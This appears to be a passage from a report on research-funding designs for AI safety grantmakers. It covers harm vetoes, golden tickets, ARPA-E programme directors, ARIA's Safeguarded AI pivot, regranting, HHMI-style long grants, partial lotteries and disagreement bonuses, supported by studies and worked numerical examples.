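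Some measurements already exist for capabilities. *Safetywashing* found that about half the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, according to its team's comment on Ngo's post. The team recommends that researchers publish this correlation instead of arguing in words that their work is about safety. A high correlation would support an objection but not settle it, because more capable models may score well on a benchmark even if working on that benchmark does nothing to make models more capable.

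Someone other than the objector must then decide whether the evidence is good enough, or the rule is an ordinary veto. Leaving that decision to a majority of the same panel would fail in the virus case, where the majority is wrong. An outside specialist is a better choice, particularly one who can hear dangerous details in private and belongs to neither the applicant's faction nor the objector's. Bostrom and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 2000s, when some people thought two published studies could help makers of biological weapons, and a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice.

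A block could also be temporary. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. A funder could suspend a grant for two months while the specialist decides whether to refuse it, approve it or attach a condition, such as withholding certain results from publication. The deadline would prevent an objector from blocking the grant just by delaying the decision.

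The larger difficulty is keeping "harm" from coming to mean "anything I oppose". In the five-funder example, each judge declines to approve a good project 40% of the time. Suppose judges at first claim harm in only a quarter of those cases, and in 50% of all harmful cases. The table shows the effect of looser definitions if every claim blocks the project:

| How judges use the right | Share objecting to a good project | Share objecting to a harmful project | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
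|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly | 10% | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| Loosely | 25% | 70% | 24% | 0.2% |
| For every project they don't approve | 40% | 90% | 8% | 0.001% |

The last row is the same as unanimity. Even strict use of the veto funds slightly fewer good projects and slightly more harmful ones than a majority vote, which funds 68% of good projects and 0.9% of harmful ones. When judges are equally well informed, the right to block therefore has no advantage over a majority vote. The case for it rests on dangers that only one or two judges can recognise.

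Judges can stretch the definition without being dishonest, because a harm may be real and still apply to almost everything the funder does. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. If that is true, it counts against nearly every technical safety grant. Wasted talent, Shlegeris's complaint about research into models' inner workings, should not be grounds for a block, however tempting, because every grant takes up people's time.

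One safeguard is to ask whether an objection would apply equally to most projects of the same kind. If so, the funder should settle it once as policy, by its ordinary vote, instead of letting one judge enforce it case by case. The objection that the company project would improve a frontier company's reputation applies to almost any safety work done there. The objection would be specific to this project if the judge could show that a regulator was about to rule on the company's next model and would probably treat the project's results as proof of safety.

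Specific objections of that kind may be uncommon, since S-process recommenders publicly disendorsed only two of 88 recipients in 2025. If so, an outside specialist could review them without delaying other grants much. The outcome of broad objections would still depend on who holds the majority. A panel dominated by people who favour working with frontier companies would presumably vote to keep doing so. A judge who wants a halt could then be right about the harm but unable to prevent it.

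## Designs that rely on one supporter, one manager or one researcher

Some funders let one person's judgment replace agreement, so that a project can be funded even when only one judge sees its promise. A right to block serves the opposite case, when only one judge sees a danger. These funders may give each reviewer a vote that overrides the panel, let a manager choose a whole set of projects, or give outsiders budgets to spend. They may also support a researcher for years and let that person choose the projects.

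### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal per round whatever the other reviewers think. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment, which offers up to 2 million kroner (roughly $300,000) for up to two years. Its panel has 21 scientists with no connection to Danish research. Three of them score each anonymous proposal, and the panel recommends about 50 a year. Each member may cast one "decisive vote" and must explain it in writing. The foundation's board makes the final decision but needs strong arguments to reject a proposal with such a vote.

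If every member used their ticket on a different proposal, tickets would account for 21 of the 50 grants. In one round they accounted for 31%, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) report in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* that about half of the ticket grants would not have been funded on their scores alone. These figures suggest that tickets change the outcome of about eight grants a year.

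In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) points out that reviewers who use their ticket before seeing colleagues' opinions may waste it on a proposal everyone likes. If they wait until after the discussion, they waste fewer tickets but may lose their nerve when they learn that everyone else dislikes the project. Villum's reviewers rate proposals independently, so they risk wasting tickets. At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, which also uses tickets, none of the winning proposals would have passed on their scores.

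Nobody has shown that the grants rescued by tickets turn out better. Feliciani expects a funder to need many years to collect enough of them for a statistical test. Villum also hides applicants' names, and its reviewers do not deliberate (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*), so any difference between its grants and other funders' could come from those features. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, report that grantees enjoyed the programme's conditions and found them less intrusive than those of ordinary grants, but this finding covers the programme as a whole, not the tickets alone.

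Interest in golden tickets is growing faster in the United States than the evidence about them. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* describes a recommendation that federal agencies adopt them. One directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) is already piloting them. Feliciani knew of no public results from the NSF's work as of October 2025, and the agency's proposal for wider trials in 2027 came without an evaluation of outcomes.

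The closest thing to a test uses conference papers. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang tried several rules for choosing which of these should have been accepted, adding 10% to the number of papers accepted each year. Wang then compared the chosen papers with papers drawn by lot, using each paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years.

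| Which rejected papers the rule picks | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most varied scores | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule is meant to imitate a golden ticket. It ranks a paper higher when the gap between its best and second-best scores is large, after adjusting for its average. A paper with scores of 9, 3 and 3 would rank above one with three 5s, though both average 5. A paper's highest score predicts citations only because papers with a high top score tend to have a high average too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score no longer predicted citations.

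Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score good enough for acceptance and the other had none. In the 698 pairs with citation records, the difference in citations was 0.2 percentile points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8.

This is fairly strong evidence that a lone high score doesn't contain information the average misses. A funder with money for a few more ordinary projects should probably go further down its ranking. But the study provides little evidence about breakthroughs. Each rule rescued 686 papers at this budget, so if one of them had risen from the 50th percentile to the top, their average percentile would have gone up by only 0.07 points. A golden ticket could be worth having for that one paper, even though the paper would barely change Wang's measure.

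The reviewers also had no tickets to use. Of the rejected papers, 62% had at least one score at or above the estimated level for acceptance, so mild support from one person was common. A reviewer who can rescue only one proposal must choose among several favourites, and that choice may reveal information that the scores do not. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers. Finished papers are also easier to judge than proposals.

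Limiting each reviewer to one ticket would help protect an AI safety fund against pet projects, because five judges could force through at most five grants. Feliciani suggests that reviewers should also explain why they expect the panel to reject the project and why it deserves money anyway. Villum's protection against favouritism would be harder to copy. Villum asks reviewers whether they can identify the applicant or institution, and in a field as small as agent foundations they often could. A ticket would also let the company project through even if another judge foresaw harm, unless a board like Villum's could still refuse it.

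### Programme managers at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, gives one person far more power than a ticket does. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. A director chooses a technical problem, invites proposals and sends them to outside reviewers, but doesn't have to follow the reviewers' scores. The head of the agency nearly always accepts the director's recommendations.

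*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. It calls a funded project "promoted" if its score was too low to win under strict ranking. The agency's battery programme, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner ranked below ninth counts as promoted. Ranked by average score, 55% of the 165 completed projects were promoted. The share would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so directors often departed from the reviewers' rankings but did not disregard them.

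When two proposals had the same average score, directors were more likely to select the one whose scores varied more. An extra point on the five-point scale for a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by about 16 percentage points. An extra point for its lowest score made no clear difference, whereas under a unanimity rule the lowest score would have decided the outcome.

The result for varied scores weakens when Goldstein and Kearney leave out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for a high top score remains. This preference may be common among researchers who decide alone. In *Choose Your Moments*, individual scientists also preferred to fund projects that reviewers disagreed on.

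Promoted projects produced about as much as the others in their first few years. The table gives Goldstein and Kearney's estimates, which adjust for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award. The ranges are approximate and based on their standard errors.

| Result | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
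| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Private funding, a new company or other market activity | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |

The ranges are too wide to show that the two groups performed equally. Even if they did, the directors may not deserve the credit. If reviewers' scores barely predict publications and patents, a director who picked low-scoring proposals at random would have done just as well. Goldstein and Kearney could not follow the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, which would have been the better comparison. (Kearney also works for an investment firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.)

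One result favours the critics, but it could be due to chance. Projects that would have been rejected under a ranking by lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Only two of the 15 comparisons, including this one, met even a loose standard of significance, and chance alone would produce one or two.

ARPA-E has several checks on favouritism and pet projects. If a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles it. Applicants can respond to their reviewers, and others can compare the director's choices with the recorded reviews. Directors' short terms limit how long one person's taste can dominate, and leave them no long career at the agency to protect by choosing safe projects.

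Directors can also plan a portfolio, which a reviewer who sees only a few proposals cannot do. The battery programme funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium, so that one mistaken premise would not make every project fail. A safety funder could similarly ask a manager to spread grants across projects based on different factions' premises.

Letting staff approve grants on their own does not guarantee that they will be bold, though. Franzoni and Veugelers describe an NSF programme for risky research that let staff approve grants without outside review from 1990 to 2006. An evaluation found it highly successful at producing transformative science, yet the staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

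### ARIA's bet on mathematical guarantees

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also relies on programme directors, including for AI safety. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who had spent years developing the idea behind it.

The programme aimed to replace trust in an AI system with proof about what it would do. People would write a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI would have to supply a certificate with each solution, showing, for example, that the chance of a blackout stayed below a set limit. A simple program can check such a certificate even when it is very hard to find. A "gatekeeper" would let through only solutions with valid certificates. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was meant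 to show that this worked in real industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can model human bodies or societies well enough to prove that an AI will not harm them. The objection is serious for an AI that gives medical or political advice, but much weaker for software, where most of what needs modelling is the code itself. Ammann concedes part of this objection, because errors in the specification and assumptions matter more as AI takes over the proving, and people still have to check for them. A panel that included sceptics of theory might well have refused to spend £59 million on this work.

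The director and a few executives changed course quickly. Dalrymple had planned to give £18 million to a team that would train specialised AI for the programme's tools. By late 2025 general-purpose models had improved so much that Dalrymple expected to select nobody. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls mentioning this to the agency's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call shortly before applications closed. Applicants had presumably already spent weeks on proposals that nobody would assess.

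The agency moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools and later dropped a planned second round of industrial applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the reason was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director.

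In a revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and concentrated on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA invited teams to apply by July 2026 either to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them. The programme will end in late 2027. By late 2026, ARIA had given up much of the original route to safer AI but was still building the tools, and it is too early to know how useful they will be.

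A committee that had to agree before starting this programme might also have had to agree before abandoning part of it, and £18 million could have gone to work that the programme's director no longer believed in. But the people who decided that the plan had failed also chose its replacement. The new focus on verified software resembles a programme that Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The new focus could draw on valuable expertise, or it could be a pet project. A record of outside reviewers' scores, like ARPA-E's, would help others judge which.

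### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several people separate budgets and lets each make grants without the others' approval. The S-process is similar, but its recommenders meet to discuss applicants and a computer program divides the money. A regrantor can hear about a project and fund it within days, which helps when grantmakers' time is scarce.

Manifund started a regranting programme in 2023, mostly for AI safety. Regrantors publish a short review of each grant, covering the main points in its favour, their reservations, how they chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission, but generally leaves the regrantor to judge the grant's merits. In 2023, for example, its regrantors gave early money to the founders of Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training.

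The published reviews only partly address favouritism. The person who knows most about an unknown researcher is often a friend, mentor or former colleague, so if Manifund banned grants to acquaintances, it would lose much of the knowledge that makes regranting useful. Disclosure lets Manifund use that knowledge and lets outsiders complain, but researchers who know no regrantor are still at a disadvantage. The reviews are also written before the work is done, so they can only predict how it will turn out. A proper test of regrantors' choices would follow up every grant, including those that led nowhere, and compare the results with those of similar-sized grants chosen by a panel.

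Small budgets limit the cost of a pet project, but they also limit what regranting can fund. If each regrantor has $200,000, the $3 million company project would need the entire budgets of 15 regrantors, which is close to requiring consensus again. Regranting is better suited to a theorist who needs $50,000 for six months. Small grants can still do large harm, so small budgets don't solve the problem of lone funders approving dangerous work.

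### Long funding of people

A funder can also choose a researcher and let that person choose the projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of US biomedical research, appointed scientists to five-year terms in the 1990s and lengthened the term to seven years in its 2018 competition. It lets them change direction and does not demand early results. A standard NIH grant supports a defined project, usually for three to five years.

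Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled HHMI's choices. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

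The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, which the study defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited work from before the appointment. Flops increased by about as much as papers overall, so the share of papers that flopped barely changed, and the extra flops apparently came from publishing more. By the same rough calculation, the share of papers that reached the top 1% rose by about 40%.

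Their papers also used more novel keywords, which suggests that they explored new subjects. But HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that did not show up in publication records, and weighting cannot correct for that. Stephan and Franzoni point out that the difference could also come from the longer grants or from HHMI's patience about early results. Some of the extra papers may also simply be due to HHMI's generous funding.

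Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Many independent AI safety researchers have no job to fall back on, so an extra year of funding might not make them bolder. A five-year commitment with a gradual end might, because it would provide some of the security that tenure gives professors. No study has directly tested either possibility in AI safety.

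Long grants remove repeated chances to lose support. Suppose a researcher on one-year grants has an 80% chance of renewal each time. A five-year project needs four renewals, so the chance of completing it is 0.8^4, or 41%. A researcher with a long grant could also react to new AI models without asking a panel's permission, much as Dalrymple did at ARIA. But the funder would find it harder to withdraw if the new direction looked useless or dangerous. It could keep the right to stop work over a specific harm and give up the right to stop work that is merely disappointing.

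HHMI still uses expert panels, but they have to agree on which scientists to fund rather than which projects. This lets scientists the panel already trusts pursue strange ideas, but it does less for a newcomer whose strange idea is the main reason to fund them. A shorter first appointment, open to people without a long record, would reduce this problem but bring back some of the pressure for quick results.

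### How good the one person has to be

In the earlier example of five judges, each judge approved 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. A majority of the five approves 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, so a manager who decides alone and is no better than one of the judges does worse than the panel. If the pool holds four bad projects for every good one, 37% of the manager's grants go to good projects, compared with 56% of the panel's. The manager has to be considerably better than an ordinary judge to match the panel.

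A manager may work full-time, read every proposal and question applicants at length, while a reviewer fits a few proposals around another job. ARPA-E's directors also had about three outside reviews of each proposal, so they had the information a panel would have. Their record supports giving a manager the final say over outside advice more than it supports doing without the advice.

A funder can reduce its dependence on any one person by appointing several managers. Suppose one manager in five would waste all the money they were given, and the funder cannot tell in advance which. With a single manager, it has a 20% chance of losing everything. If it divides the money equally among five managers chosen independently, it has a 67% chance of losing at least a fifth, but only about a 0.03% chance of losing it all. Five managers from the same safety faction would give much less protection.

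Someone must also choose the managers, and a board that requires agreement on every appointment will tend to hire people no faction objects to. Those managers may then fund similarly uncontroversial projects. The board could instead let each faction name one manager with a separate budget, but it would then have to decide which groups count as factions and how much money each gets.

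## Lotteries and scoring that takes account of disagreement

A funder can also keep its panel and change what it does with the scores. In a partial lottery, a disputed project gets a chance of funding instead of a refusal. Alternatively, the funder can add points to a project's average score when judges disagree about it.

### Drawing lots for disputed projects

Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, proposed a simple version of the partial lottery. Each reviewer ranks the proposals independently. The funder accepts those that every reviewer puts at the top, rejects those that every reviewer puts at the bottom, and draws lots among the rest for the remaining money.

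The argument depends on a distinction between innovations, which apply known technology in new ways, and inventions, whose uses nobody can foresee. Reviewers judge innovations fairly well but undervalue inventions, especially if they are short of time or imagination. In Brezis's most general example, three reviewers value ten projects and the funder can afford four. These are the six projects with a chance of funding:

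| Project | Reviewers' values | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190, 190, 190 | 190 | 190 |
| B | 150, 160, 200 | 170 | 200 |
| C | 110, 120, 140 | 123 | 140 |
| D | 105, 115, 145 | 122 | 145 |
| E | 90, 100, 140 | 110 | 170 |
| F | 30, 80, 160 | 90 | 310 |

Averaging selects A, B, C and D, which are worth 675 in total. Brezis's rule accepts A, B and D, which all three reviewers put in their top four, and picks the last grant at random from C, E and F. Its selections are worth 742 on average, and the best possible four are worth 870.

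But the reviewers in this example never overestimate anything, so the highest score for a project is always the most accurate. A champion rule, which ranks projects by their highest score, would choose A, B, D and F, for a total of 845. A lottery is therefore better than a champion rule only if enthusiasts are sometimes wrong. The lottery also beats averaging only if F is worth more than 110, and Brezis assumes that it is worth 310.

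The bland and divisive projects from the earlier five-judge example show how much a draw can soften a unanimity rule, which funded them 33% and 0.8% of the time. Suppose the funder accepts unanimous approvals and gives every project with mixed votes a 25% chance. The chances of funding are then

bland: 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 50%

divisive: 0.008 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 25%

The table compares this wide draw with a narrow one, in which the funder accepts projects with four or five votes and gives those with three a 50% chance. The last two columns use the earlier projects, where each judge approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

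| Rule | Bland | Divisive | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 33% | 0.8% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Wide draw | 50% | 25% | 38% | 21% |
| Narrow draw | 84% | 21% | 68% | 10% |
| Majority | 94% | 34% | 84% | 16% |

The wide draw helps the divisive project, but it discards much of the judges' information because a project with one vote gets the same odds as a project with four. If the pool has four bad projects for every good one, only 31% of the wide draw's grants would go to good projects, compared with 56% under majority voting and 64% under the narrow draw. The narrow draw gives the divisive project almost the same chance as the wide draw does.

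A panel of rival factions would make the wide draw even less selective. If each faction votes for its own projects and against the others', nearly every proposal gets mixed votes and the process is close to a pure lottery. A lone objector also keeps considerable power, since one no vote cuts a project's chance of being funded from 100% to 25%.

### What funders have found

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a much narrower draw. According to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, it may draw lots only when the funding cutoff falls within a group of proposals of the same quality. It tried this with postdoctoral fellowships from 2018 to 2020 and then, as Research Professional News reported, extended it to all its schemes. EMBO, a European organisation for life scientists, describes mixed reactions from Swiss panel members, growing acceptance and fewer responses from applicants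 than expected.

A tie-break like this does little for divisive projects, because most of them have average scores well below the funding line. Wang cites data from one Swiss call in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer score above the line. Of those 53, only the ones that tied at the line could have entered a draw.

Other funders set a minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the ERC, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council among those that have done so. It objects that a funder using this method can reject a proposal and fund a clearly weaker one. If the minimum is 5 out of 10, for example, a proposal that every reviewer gives a 9 has the same chance of being funded as one that every reviewer gives a 5.

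The British Academy has used this method since 2022 for humanities and social science grants of up to £10,000. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applications meet the standard. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, so a proposal that met the standard had roughly a one in three chance of being funded.

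The number of applications rose by about 70% after the change. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. The lottery therefore seems to have had more effect on who applied than on their chances of success. The academy also wanted the lottery to reduce its assessors' work, but with roughly 1,100 applications instead of 600, it does so only if checking a proposal against the standard takes less than 55% as long as the old review did. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the research.

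The Volkswagen Foundation has more evidence on results. Its *Experiment!* programme offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering, and added a lottery in 2017. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous proposals per round and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew as many as the jury had picked.

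In both the jury's group and the lottery group, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that patents and effects on careers were also very similar. But if each group contained about 70 projects, chance could hide a difference of 16 percentage points in the share that published. The lottery pool also included the jury's favourites, which may have made the groups more alike. And a count of projects that published anything is weak evidence of whether either group included a breakthrough.

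It is less clear whether the funded work became riskier. Among grantees, 84% said the lottery encouraged applications for risky research and 80% said it gave such research a better chance, but these people had all won money under the system. Women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, mainly because the lottery favoured early-career researchers, but younger or more diverse grantees are not necessarily doing riskier work.

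A stronger test would measure the research itself and include applicants who did not get funding. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of this kind for the Austrian Science Fund, which has run a lottery programme since 2019. The evaluation compares funded and unfunded applicants and uses one of the fund's conventional programmes as a benchmark.

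### Adding points for disagreement

A funder could favour the proposals that divide the panel most, instead of treating all disputed proposals alike. To find out whether biomedical researchers would want this, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked 313 who had held NIH grants to rank real projects in sets of four for *Choose Your Moments*. Each project came with thirty invented reviewer scores and their average and standard deviation. The experimenters varied the scores at random, so they could estimate how much participants valued disagreement separately from a high average.

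With scores recoded so that 9 was best, participants would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A scoring rule that copied their preferences would be

adjusted score = average + 0.1 × variance

The imaginary company project scored 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1, for an average of 5.0 and a variance of 10. Its adjusted score is 6.0, the same as the dataset that every judge gave a 6, so even this modest bonus can matter when judges are deeply divided.

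Most projects would gain much less. When Carson and colleagues applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of project scores, about 5% of the funded projects changed on average. Participants whose own research was close to a project's subject valued disagreement more, and applying their preferences changed about 10% of the funded projects. A programme that makes 20 grants would therefore replace one or two of them.

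The scientists favored disagreement even when the highest and lowest scores were held constant, so they did not seem to be looking only for a lone champion. They also gave no extra credit to projects whose scores fell into two clusters, which is a warning for AI safety, where rival factions may well produce such scores. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects and then had to cut one. They tended to cut a project with more varied scores than the ones they kept, so their preference for disagreement may weaken when money is short.

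The experiment shows what these scientists wanted, but nobody knows whether their choices would have led to better research. Only about 9% of those contacted completed either experiment, and displaying the standard deviation may have encouraged participants to use it. Thirty scores also give a much better estimate of disagreement than most panels can. With five independent scores from a normal distribution, the typical error in an estimate of the variance is about 70% of its true value, compared with about 26% for thirty scores. Many bonuses for disagreement on a small panel would therefore reward chance differences in the scores.

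### Whether disputed projects do better

Giving projects a bonus when reviewers disagree makes sense only if, among projects with the same average score, the disputed ones tend to be more valuable. Gius found this for start-ups, but the evidence for research projects is much weaker.

| Study | Sample | Do higher averages predict success? | Does disagreement predict success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 227 funded biomedical grants | Yes | No |
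| Xie and colleagues | Papers submitted to ICLR | Yes | Yes |
| Wang | Rejected ICLR papers | Yes | Unclear |
| Huang | Accepted ICLR papers | No | No |

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied grants from a competition that funded 11% of applicants. Proposals with better average scores led to more citations, but neither the standard deviation of the scores nor the gap between the highest and lowest made a detectable difference. If disagreement marked long shots, citations should also have varied more among disputed projects, but they did not visibly do so.

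This null result provides little evidence about projects that one reviewer loved and the rest disliked, because the sample includes only funded grants and such proposals would almost never have been funded. Among the funded grants, disagreement was strongly correlated with the worst score (0.80) and hardly at all with the best (0.05), so Barnett and colleagues mainly tested whether projects with a lone critic do better.

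Data from ICLR, the machine learning conference, include rejected papers. *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?* (Xie, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that papers with more inconsistent reviews tended to receive more citations. Among Wang's rejected papers, the most disputed had no clear advantage over a lottery after two years but were 3.6 percentile points ahead after three (interval 0.5 to 7.1). The two-year results varied by conference year, from 3.1 points below the lottery for 2024 to 6.7 above it for 2021.

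Citations may be a poor measure of whether a paper opened a new direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) instead measured how far later work moved away from the work a paper had built on. This measure had essentially no correlation with either reviewer disagreement or the average reviewer score. It also has problems, since it places one prize-winning paper in the bottom tenth.

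*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that disagreement among reviewers lowered the chance of acceptance for ICLR papers with high or borderline average scores, and sometimes raised it for papers with low ones. Studies of accepted papers may therefore omit some of the disputed papers that a bonus for disagreement would get accepted.

The research evidence does not justify a large bonus. A small one would change few decisions, so it would probably do little damage, but it would also do little to make a cautious funder bolder.

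### How reviewers could game the bonus

Even when scores were simply averaged, some NIH reviewers raised the scores of proposals they liked and lowered those of competitors, according to research that Carson and colleagues cite. NIH changed its scoring system partly to discourage this. Giving proposals a bonus for variance in their scores would create new opportunities for this kind of manipulation.

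Suppose five judges all think a proposal deserves a 5, but two of them want to help the applicant. If those two score it 9 and 1 instead, the average is still 5, but the variance rises from 0 to 6.4, which raises the adjusted score to 5.64 without their having to persuade anyone.

The rule also changes how much each judge's score counts. With a panel of n judges, raising one judge's score slightly changes the adjusted score at a rate of

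(1/n) × [1 + 0.2 × (judge's score − average)]

A judge whose score is four points above the average has 1.8 times the usual influence, while one four points below has only 0.2 times. This rewards exaggerated praise and weakens criticism. Once a judge's score is more than five points below the average, lowering it further helps the project. If four judges give a 9, a fifth can raise the adjusted score from 8.38 to 8.42 by giving a 1 instead of a 3. With a larger bonus of 0.3 points per unit of variance, this reversal would start only 1.7 points below the average.

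The same arithmetic weakens a warning about harm. If the judge who gave the company project a 1 had given it a 4, its plain average would have been 5.6 instead of 5.0, and its adjusted score 6.26 instead of 6.0. The warning therefore lowers the adjusted score less than half as much as it lowers the plain average, so a funder that rewards disagreement should ask about harm separately from merit.

Using disagreement only to break ties would limit the damage from judges who manufacture it, because they could help only a project that had already tied on its average score. Carson and colleagues think this would come fairly close to the scientists' preferences, and ties are common when a few reviewers score in whole numbers.

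### What a draw can correct

A lottery makes sense when a panel cannot reliably rank disputed projects, as is often the case near the funding line, even without evidence that those projects are better. Wang describes a reanalysis of Australian grant scores in which 59% of 620 funded proposals would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Wang also cites a US heart and lung institute that temporarily funded 165 grants below its usual line. They produced about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above it, with no statistically clear difference. Choosing at random near the line may therefore work about as well as using a fine ranking.

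A lottery can also correct a modest bias against novel proposals. Suppose the funding line is 7.0, reviewers mark novel proposals down by half a point, and the funder gives every proposal between 6.5 and 7.5 a 50% chance. A novel proposal that deserves 7.2 scores 6.7. It would lose under strict ranking, but the lottery gives it an even chance. If reviewers took off a whole point, the same proposal would score 6.2 and not enter the draw. A wider band would include it, along with many proposals that deserved their low scores.

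A lottery gives an exceptional project no better odds than any other. If 20 disputed proposals compete for five grants, each has a 25% chance, even if one is worth 100 times as much as any other. A judge whose five favourites included that project half the time would double its chance. So a champion rule suits a dispute better than a lottery only if somebody can do better than guess. This is hard to tell in practice, because champions tend to be confident either way.

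A lottery does not screen out dangerous projects either. The company project, with two votes out of five, would enter Brezis's lottery even though one judge believes it would do harm. The funder would have to settle that objection before the draw, for example through a right to block. Existing lotteries offer little guidance, since they mostly award small grants for research whose worst likely outcome is wasted money.

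Lotteries can, however, help funders learn whether disputed projects are worth backing. A lottery picks winners at random, so a funder that followed both winners and losers could measure what its grants achieved. It could also compare the disputed projects that won with the projects all its judges had approved. Neither comparison would quickly settle the question about breakthroughs. If 5% of disputed projects were exceptional, a funder that drew 20 a year would expect only one exceptional project among them. AI safety funders would therefore probably need to pool their records to get an answer in time to use it.
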